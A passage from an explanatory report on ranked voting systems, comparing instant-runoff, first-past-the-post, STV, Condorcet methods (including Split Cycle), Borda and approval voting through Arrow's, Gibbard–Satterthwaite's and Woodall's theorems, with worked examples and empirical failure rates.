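The 4.5 percent comes from Lepelley and colleagues (1996), whose estimates ranged from 1.76 to 4.51 percent depending on how voters behave. The 51 percent comes from Ornstein and Norman (2014), and the English figures come from Miller's 2017 paper. For the two-round system, one study in the survey estimated that 20 percent of past French presidential elections had probably been vulnerable to a monotonicity failure. France has held only eleven direct presidential elections since 1965, so 20 percent is about two elections.

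The left-right figure can be worked out by hand from Miller's condition that the centrist must have the fewest first choices but more than a quarter of them. If voters agree on the order L, C, R, only four rankings are possible, and two of those put C first. When every division of the voters among the four is equally likely, the density of first-choice shares is proportional to C's share, c, and equals 6c. For a given c between 1/4 and 1/3, L's share can be anything from c to 1 − 2c, a range of 1 − 3c. The probability is therefore

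∫ 6c(1 − 3c) dc, from 1/4 to 1/3, which is 5/288, or about 1.7 percent.

The same condition helps to explain why the figure rises to about half in a near-tie. When each candidate has close to a third of the first choices, the one who drops out has more than a quarter, so the condition depends only on whether that candidate would have beaten the winner head to head. If second choices are hard to predict, the chance of this is close to half.

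The 51 percent and 1 percent figures can both be correct. The higher number is the risk when three candidates are level, and the lower one is the risk before anybody knows how close the election will be. Only 13 of the 135 elections in the California search at the beginning of this section had three competitive candidates. Using ballots from 521 one-seat elections, Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023) similarly found that voting rules in general disagree about the winner more often when an election is closer to a tie.

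Adding candidates to a simulation can raise the failure rate even more than making the race closer. In one model in McCune and Graham-Squire's survey, which defines monotonicity more broadly, the share of elections with a failure approaches 100 percent as the number of candidates grows. Real elections with many candidates rarely resemble this model, because most of the extra candidates have few supporters and are eliminated without affecting the order of the leading candidates.

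### Why simulations find more failures than real ballots

The impartial anonymous culture model is unrealistic, but it nearly matches American elections in how often a candidate wins a majority of first choices. This happens in 56 percent of three-candidate elections under the model and in 54 percent of the 421 American elections that Fox and Bruyns studied. Among elections without a majority winner, upward monotonicity failures occur in 10.3 percent under the model and in about 2 percent of real American elections.

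Cycles explain most of the gap. Under the impartial anonymous culture, one in 16 three-candidate elections has no Condorcet winner, compared with two of Todd and Volić's 538 elections. In the model, three-fifths of the upward failures occur in elections with a cycle. Without those failures, the rate among elections with no majority winner falls from 10.3 percent to 4.1 percent.

Real voters produce few cycles because they largely agree on which candidates are similar, even if they disagree about which are good. In Burlington and Alaska, few voters who ranked more than one candidate put the middle candidate last. Models that assume this kind of agreement also produce few cycles. More than 99 percent of the state-by-state elections that McCune and colleagues simulated had a Condorcet winner.

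The same assumption inflates spoiler rates. Under the impartial anonymous culture, FPTP has a spoiler in 17.4 percent of three-candidate elections and IRV in 9.2 percent. Cycles, which neither rule can avoid, account for 6.25 percentage points of each figure. The rest are elections in which the rule misses a Condorcet winner, 11.1 percent for FPTP and 3.0 percent for IRV. Excluding cycles raises the ratio between the two rates from less than two to almost four, which is one reason to be careful with claims that FPTP has a fixed multiple of IRV's spoilers.

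The rest of the gap between 4.1 and 2 percent could exist because the programs missed some failures or because voters leave candidates unranked. The number of real cases is also so small that chance alone could account for it.

### What short ballots hide

In 95 of the 182 American elections, or 52 percent, so many ballots were exhausted by the last round that the winner finished with less than half of all the ballots cast. This was far more common than any other problem in these elections. Election rules are part of the reason. In 72 of the elections, voters were not allowed to rank enough candidates to give a complete order, and 57 of those winners fell short of half. In the other 110, voters could rank every candidate, and 38 winners fell short.

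In the extreme case, San Francisco's District 10 race in 2010, the winner had 24.3 percent of all ballots cast in the last round. Dickerson, Martin and McCune, in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, studied 1,171 ranked elections and found that limiting how many candidates voters could rank seldom changed the winner, as long as they could rank at least three.

Even when exhausted ballots don't change the winner, they make it harder to tell whether the election failed. In the earlier 100-voter election, short ballots can make R look like the Condorcet winner although most voters prefer C, so a search of the ballots would find no failure. Researchers who count only recorded preferences may therefore underestimate how often IRV fails by voters' actual opinions.

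The error can also go the other way. Some voters leave candidates off because they see no difference between them, so their ballots already record their full preferences. Fully ranked ballots can also be misleading. Where the law requires voters to number every candidate, as for Australia's House of Representatives, some lower rankings may be arbitrary, and a head-to-head result that depends on them could show a failure that doesn't reflect voters' real preferences.

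## Which failures any ranked voting system must accept

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) sometimes fails to elect a Condorcet winner, lets a losing candidate change the result, or makes a candidate lose by gaining votes. First-past-the-post (FPTP) and the single transferable vote (STV) also have failures. A different rule could avoid some of these, but theorists have proved that no rule can avoid them all and have identified which desirable properties are incompatible.

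### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked which methods can turn voters' rankings into one ranking for the whole group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions:

- **Any ballots:** The method gives a result for every possible ballot profile.
- **A ranking:** The result puts the candidates in order, perhaps with ties, and never contains a cycle.
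- **Unanimity:** If every voter prefers X to Y, the result puts X above Y.
- **No dictator:** There is no voter whose preference for one candidate over another always becomes the group's.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** The order of X and Y in the result depends only on how each voter orders X and Y.

Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no ranked voting method meets all five of his conditions. Majority voting on each pair of candidates fails only the requirement to produce a consistent ranking, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Borda count fails only independence of irrelevant alternatives.

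Geanakoplos (2005) gives a four-step argument in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*. Suppose a method meets every condition except perhaps the ban on dictators, and take three candidates, A, B and C.

1. If every voter ranks B either first or last, the group must rank B first or last too. Suppose instead that the group had A at least level with B, and B at least level with C. Every voter could then move C above A without changing how they order B against either of them, because B is at one end of every ballot. By independence, the group would still have A at least level with B and B at least level with C, and so A at least level with C. But every voter now prefers C to A, so this contradicts unanimity.
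2. Start with B last on every ballot, so that the group ranks B last, and let the voters move B to the top one at a time. At the end, the group ranks B first. By step 1, B can never be in the middle, so B must jump from last to first when one particular voter, V, makes the change.
3. V decides between A and C. Let V rank A, B, C. Leave B where it was on everyone else's ballot at that moment, and let the others order A and C as they like. Everyone orders A and B as they did just before V's change, so the group puts A above B. Everyone orders B and C as they did just after it, so the group puts B above C. The group therefore puts A above C, even if V is the only voter who does.
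4. The same argument with C in B's role produces a voter who decides between A and B. V's change in step 2 altered the group's order of A and B, so that voter can only be V. The same goes for B and C, so V is a dictator.

### Independence and spoilers

Arrow's independence condition compares two ballot profiles with the same candidates, whereas the test for a spoiler compares the same opinions with and without one candidate. Arrow himself seems to have confused the two. He illustrated his condition with a candidate who dies after the vote, which changes the set of candidates but not how voters rank the survivors.

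FPTP, IRV and the Borda count all treat a candidate whom everybody ranks last as if that candidate were absent. Under any such rule, every spoiler breaks independence. In the 100-voter election, moving L to the bottom of every ballot makes C win instead of R, although nobody has changed their mind about C and R. A rule can also break independence without a spoiler, in the way it orders the losers.

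Some theorists think Arrow's independence condition is too strong. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objects to the word "irrelevant", since Ralph Nader was on the ballot in 2000 and voters' opinions of him were as observable as their opinions of Bush and Gore. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, argues that the condition is unjustifiably strong and proposes a weaker one, which lets the group's order of X and Y also depend on how many candidates each voter places between them. The Borda count satisfies this weaker condition.

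Relaxing Arrow's condition does not get rid of spoilers, however. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a majority decides any two-candidate race, then every possible winner depends on a spoiler. If A wins, for example, C would have won had B withdrawn. This happened in a 2021 Minneapolis council race.

Giving up majority rule between two candidates does not help either. In *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) considered rules that choose a single winner from three or more potential candidates using only the voters' rankings of those who stand. Suppose such a rule always elects a candidate whom every voter ranks first and has no spoilers as defined here, meaning that its winner never changes when one losing candidate withdraws from the full field. They proved that one voter must then be a dictator, at least in elections where at most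 one potential candidate stays out. In *Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice*, Ehlers and Weymark (2001) later gave a shorter proof based on a relative of Arrow's theorem.

These theorems show that each rule they cover has a spoiler for at least one ballot profile, not that all rules are equally prone to spoilers. A Condorcet method, for example, can have spoilers only when there is no Condorcet winner, which is rare in real elections.

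### Tactical voting

*Strategic candidacy, monotonicity, and strategy-proofness* (2005) shows that a rule that met Dutta and colleagues' conditions would give voters no reason to vote tactically. Their result therefore also follows from an older theorem, which Gibbard, in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers voting rules that do not use chance and under which at least three different candidates can win. Under any such rule, either one voter is a dictator or a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by misstating their preferences. Gibbard's version also covers ballots that are not rankings. Unless one voter is a dictator, a voter's best vote must sometimes depend on how other people vote.

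Voting rules that use chance can remove any reason to vote dishonestly. For example, officials could draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice, but a candidate with 5 percent of first choices would then have a one-in-twenty chance of winning.

The theorem does not show how often tactical voting helps, how much voters gain from it or how much they need to know to use it. With 100 voters and three candidates, there are 96,560,646 possible ballot profiles, counting only how many voters cast each ranking. The theorem holds even if a voter could gain by voting tactically in only one of them. Both FPTP and IRV are manipulable in Gibbard's sense, but Eggers and Nowacki's estimates, described earlier, put the average benefit of tactical voting much higher under FPTP.

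The theorem is also about one voter acting alone. In the 100-voter election, no voter can gain alone under IRV, because a single changed ballot cannot save C from elimination, and voters who prefer L to R already count for L in the last round. But five of L's supporters can gain together by ranking C first.

### What later-no-harm and monotonicity exclude

The British mathematician Douglas Woodall worked out which properties a ranked voting rule can combine. Three of these are later-no-harm, its counterpart later-no-help, and a majority condition, and IRV has all three. Later-no-help means that adding a lower choice to a ballot never helps a candidate ranked above it. The majority condition means that if more than half of the voters rank the same group of candidates above everybody else, someone from that group must win.

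Woodall (1997), in *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules*, considers rules that treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, and that rarely produce ties. His main results for a single seat are these:

| If a rule has | It cannot also have |
|---|---|
| A guarantee of electing the Condorcet winner | Later-no-harm |
| A guarantee of electing the Condorcet winner | Later-no-help |
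| Later-no-harm, later-no-help and the majority condition | Upward monotonicity |
| Later-no-harm, later-no-help and the majority condition | Freedom from no-show failures |

By Moulin's theorem, no Condorcet method can avoid no-show failures when there are four or more candidates. A Condorcet method can still be monotonic and meet the majority condition.

Fifteen voters are enough to show why later-no-harm conflicts with electing the Condorcet winner:

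| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 3 | A only |
| 3 | B only |
| 3 | C only |
| 2 | A, C, B |
| 2 | B, A, C |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The three candidates are in equivalent positions, so a rule that treats them alike must give each a one-in-three chance of winning. Suppose the three voters who named only A add B as their second choice. B then beats A by 7 votes to 5 and C by 8 to 7, so a Condorcet method must elect B. A's chance falls from one in three to zero because A's supporters gave a second choice. Woodall shows that the conflict also arises in very similar elections without a tie.

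The conflict depends on short ballots, so one might require a rule to elect the Condorcet winner only when every voter ranks every candidate. Woodall found a rule that meets this weaker requirement and satisfies later-no-help, but he also proved that no rule can meet it and satisfy both later-no-help and later-no-harm.

Monotonicity conflicts with a different set of properties. *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules* (Woodall, 1996) sketches a proof, using 100 voters, that no rule can satisfy later-no-harm, later-no-help and the majority condition while also ensuring that a winner never loses because other voters switch to naming only that winner.

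1. If every ballot names one candidate, the candidate with the most votes must win, ties aside. With 34 votes for A, 33 for B and 33 for C, A wins. If A's voters add B second, A still wins, by later-no-harm.
2. Three of B's voters now switch to C, so that 34 voters rank A then B, 30 name B and 36 name C. B lost with 33 votes and so cannot win with 30. A cannot win either, because C would win if A's voters had named only A, and adding B cannot help A. So C wins.
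3. Four of A's voters switch to naming only C, which leaves 30 for A then B, 30 for B and 40 for C. C must still win.
4. B's 30 voters add A second. By later-no-help this cannot help B, so B still loses. A and B are now in identical positions, so A loses too and C wins. But 60 voters rank both A and B above C, so the majority condition requires A or B to win.

In a fuller paper, Woodall proves the same result for ordinary monotonicity, which concerns voters moving a candidate up without reordering the others.

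A monotonic rule must therefore lack at least one of the three properties, but different rules can lack different ones. FPTP fails the majority condition. In the 230-voter election, it elects R although 130 voters rank both A and S above R.

Woodall's own proposal, descending acquiescing coalitions, fails later-no-harm. For each set of candidates, it counts the voters who rank nobody outside the set above anybody in it. It then takes the sets in order from the largest count, eliminating every candidate outside each set and skipping any set that would eliminate everyone still remaining. In the 100-voter election, 51 voters support the set of C and R, which eliminates L, and 49 support the set of L and C, which eliminates R, so C wins.

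This rule is monotonic and has no no-show failures. It can miss a Condorcet winner in other elections, it needs a computer, and Woodall found no sensible way to extend it to several seats. He still preferred it to IRV.

### Three alternatives on the 100-voter election

The best-known alternatives to IRV can all elect C in the 100-voter election, but each pays for it in a different way.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
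|---|---|---|
| Condorcet method | C beats L by 64 to 36 and R by 63 to 37 | C |
| Borda count | C 127, R 88, L 85 | C |
| Approval voting, if everybody approves one candidate | R 37, L 36, C 27 | R |
| Approval voting, if everybody approves two | C 100, R 51, L 49 | C |

A Condorcet method gives up later-no-harm, so voters may have a reason to leave a strong rival off their ballots. The effect of doing so depends on how the method handles cycles. Todd and Volić note that the usual Condorcet methods, such as minimax, ranked pairs and the Schulze method, differ only when there is a cycle. In a three-candidate cycle, they all set aside the narrowest of the three wins.

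Suppose R's 37 supporters leave C off their ballots. L then beats C by 36 to 27, C beats R by 63 to 37, and R beats L by 51 to 49. R's win over L is the narrowest, so L, the candidate R's supporters like least, wins. If L's 36 supporters leave C off instead, R, the candidate they like least, beats both rivals and wins. Neither side can gain from this tactic in the 100-voter election.

The tactic can work in other elections. Suppose 45 voters rank R, C, L, 20 rank C, R, L and 35 rank L, C, R. C is the Condorcet winner, beating R by 55 to 45 and L by 65 to 35. If R's supporters leave C off their ballots, L beats C by 35 to 20, C beats R by 55 to 45 and R beats L by 65 to 35. C's win over R is now the narrowest of the three, so R wins. At least 41 of the 45 would have to take part, but they would risk little by trying, because C would usually still win if fewer did. Under IRV they would have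 no reason to hide their second choice, because C is eliminated first and R wins whether or not they rank C.

**The Borda count** is monotonic, satisfies reinforcement and avoids no-show failures, but it is very sensitive to which candidates stand. If two more candidates entered the 100-voter election and every voter ranked them directly below R, R would win by 288 points to C's 253. A party could therefore win by nominating more candidates. A candidate can be a spoiler without any first choices. B wins only because C is standing in the earlier election where 51 voters rank A, B, C and 49 rank B, C, A.

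Voters can also hurt C under the Borda count by leaving C off their ballots. If all 73 supporters of L and R did so, and unranked candidates got no points, C would fall from 127 points to 54 and R, the FPTP winner, would beat L by 88 to 85. Fox and Bruyns recounted 421 American elections with five versions of the Borda count and found no monotonicity failures, but they found more elections than under IRV in which voters could have gained by shortening their ballots or by moving a compromise candidate to the top.

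Approval voting does not ask for rankings, so the ballot profile does not determine the winner. C wins if more than about 17 percent of the voters in each group approve both their first and second choices. But approving a second candidate can make a voter's first choice lose. If 11 of R's supporters also approve C and nobody else approves a second candidate, C beats R by 38 to 37.

Under approval voting, removing a loser never changes the winner if the remaining approvals stay the same, because no candidate's total depends on who else is standing. But if L's 36 supporters approve only L and L withdraws, their ballots approve none of the remaining candidates, although all 36 prefer C to R. Most of them would presumably vote differently without L on the ballot, so L's withdrawal could still change the winner.

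### Split Cycle

Holliday and Pacuit accept that some spoilers are unavoidable and try to prevent the rest. Their rule, Split Cycle, is a Condorcet method that works in two steps:

1. In every cycle, find the win with the smallest margin.
2. After doing this for all cycles, discard those wins. A candidate who loses none of the remaining contests wins the election.

For example, suppose A beats B by 1,000 votes, B beats C by 2,000 and C beats A by 3,000. Split Cycle discards A's win over B. B still beats C and C beats A, so B is the only undefeated candidate and wins.

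C is a spoiler here under this report's definition, because A would beat B if C withdrew. Holliday and Pacuit do not count this as a fault, since C beats A by the largest of the three margins, so A has a poor claim to the seat. Under Split Cycle, a candidate who would win without the newcomer, and whom a majority prefers to the newcomer, remains undefeated when the newcomer stands. IRV and FPTP do not protect C in this way in the 100-voter election, where C would win without L and 64 voters prefer C to L.

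Split Cycle is also monotonic and independent of clones, and it never elects a Condorcet loser. Under Split Cycle, extra ballots that rank a candidate alone in first place cannot make that candidate lose, and extra ballots that rank a candidate last cannot make that candidate win. IRV has only the first guarantee. Split Cycle can have both despite Duddy's theorem, described earlier, because that theorem depends on ballots that rank candidates equally.

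Split Cycle's main weakness is that it can leave several candidates undefeated when four or more stand, even if no contest is tied. Another method, such as a lottery or a runoff, must then choose among them, and a candidate whom Split Cycle protects can still lose at that stage.

### The systems compared

The table covers STV with several seats and uses Split Cycle as the Condorcet method. It ignores ties and assumes that the same people vote in both rounds of a two-round election.

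| Property | FPTP | Two-round | IRV | STV | Condorcet method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no spoilers | No | No | No | No | No |
| Never rewards tactical voting | No | No | No | No | No |
| Elects the Condorcet winner | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Never elects the Condorcet loser | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The candidate with the fewest first choices is never a spoiler | No | No | Yes | No | No |
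| Independent of clones | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meets the majority condition | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Later-no-harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monotonic | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Has no no-show failures | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Satisfies reinforcement | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Counting the entries is a poor way to choose a system. FPTP does well in the last four rows because it ignores everything except first choices, which is also why it fails most of the other rows. The table omits STV's chief merit, proportional representation, because the other four systems fill only one seat. Some Condorcet methods do worse than Split Cycle. Minimax, for example, fails the majority condition.

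### The case for accepting IRV's failures

Woodall's results are a good defence of IRV for anyone who thinks a voter's lower choices should neither help nor hurt the higher ones. He proved that, among the properties he studied, only two combinations that include both later-no-harm and later-no-help cannot be extended with another property. One belongs to FPTP and the other to IRV, and only IRV's includes the majority condition. Any system with later-no-harm, later-no-help and the majority condition must therefore fail monotonicity, however it eliminates candidates.

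If a system satisfies later-no-harm, officials can also truthfully tell voters that ranking more candidates cannot hurt their favourite. Under a Condorcet method it can, so parties may have a reason to discourage voters from ranking more candidates.

Nobody knows how often parties would do this. Holliday and Pacuit wrote in 2021 that no government elections used Condorcet methods, although several private organisations and more than 15,000 online polls had. Most of the evidence that cycles are rare comes from elections in which voters had no reason to hide their lower choices, so it may make Condorcet methods look better than they would be in government elections.

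IRV's defenders can add that its failures are uncommon in real elections, although that record leaves out any compromise candidates who never stood.

### The case for a Condorcet method

Most of the failures that a Condorcet method cannot avoid occur only when there is a cycle before or after the ballots change. IRV can fail without a cycle, as it did in Burlington and Alaska.

Arrow's theorem is also much less restrictive when voters agree on a left-right order of the candidates. If the number of voters is odd, majority voting on each pair then produces a ranking without cycles, and it meets all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement to give a result for every possible profile. Tactical voting also becomes less of a problem if every ballot has to fit the left-right line. A Condorcet method then elects the median voter's favourite, and voters to the right of the median could change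 the result only by pretending to be on the left, which would move it further from their own position. Real ballots do not have to fit the line, though, and a voter can depart from it by leaving C off, for example.

Later-no-harm may also matter less than IRV's supporters think. *Properties of Preferential Election Rules* (Woodall, 1994) reports that Michael Dummett called the idea that later choices should neither help nor harm earlier ones "quite unreasonable". IRV protects a voter's favourite by ignoring the second choice until the favourite is eliminated. Sometimes the second choice has already been eliminated by then, as Begich had been for the Palin supporters who ranked him second in Alaska.

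Both IRV and Condorcet methods can reward tactical voting, so the practical question is which tactics voters would actually use. L's supporters can elect C by voting sincerely under a Condorcet method, but they have to vote tactically to do so under IRV. In the election where hiding a second choice works, R's party has to persuade at least 41 of its 45 supporters to hide theirs. Parties can organise that kind of discipline, as French parties do when they withdraw candidates, but voters would also have to give up their say between C and L.
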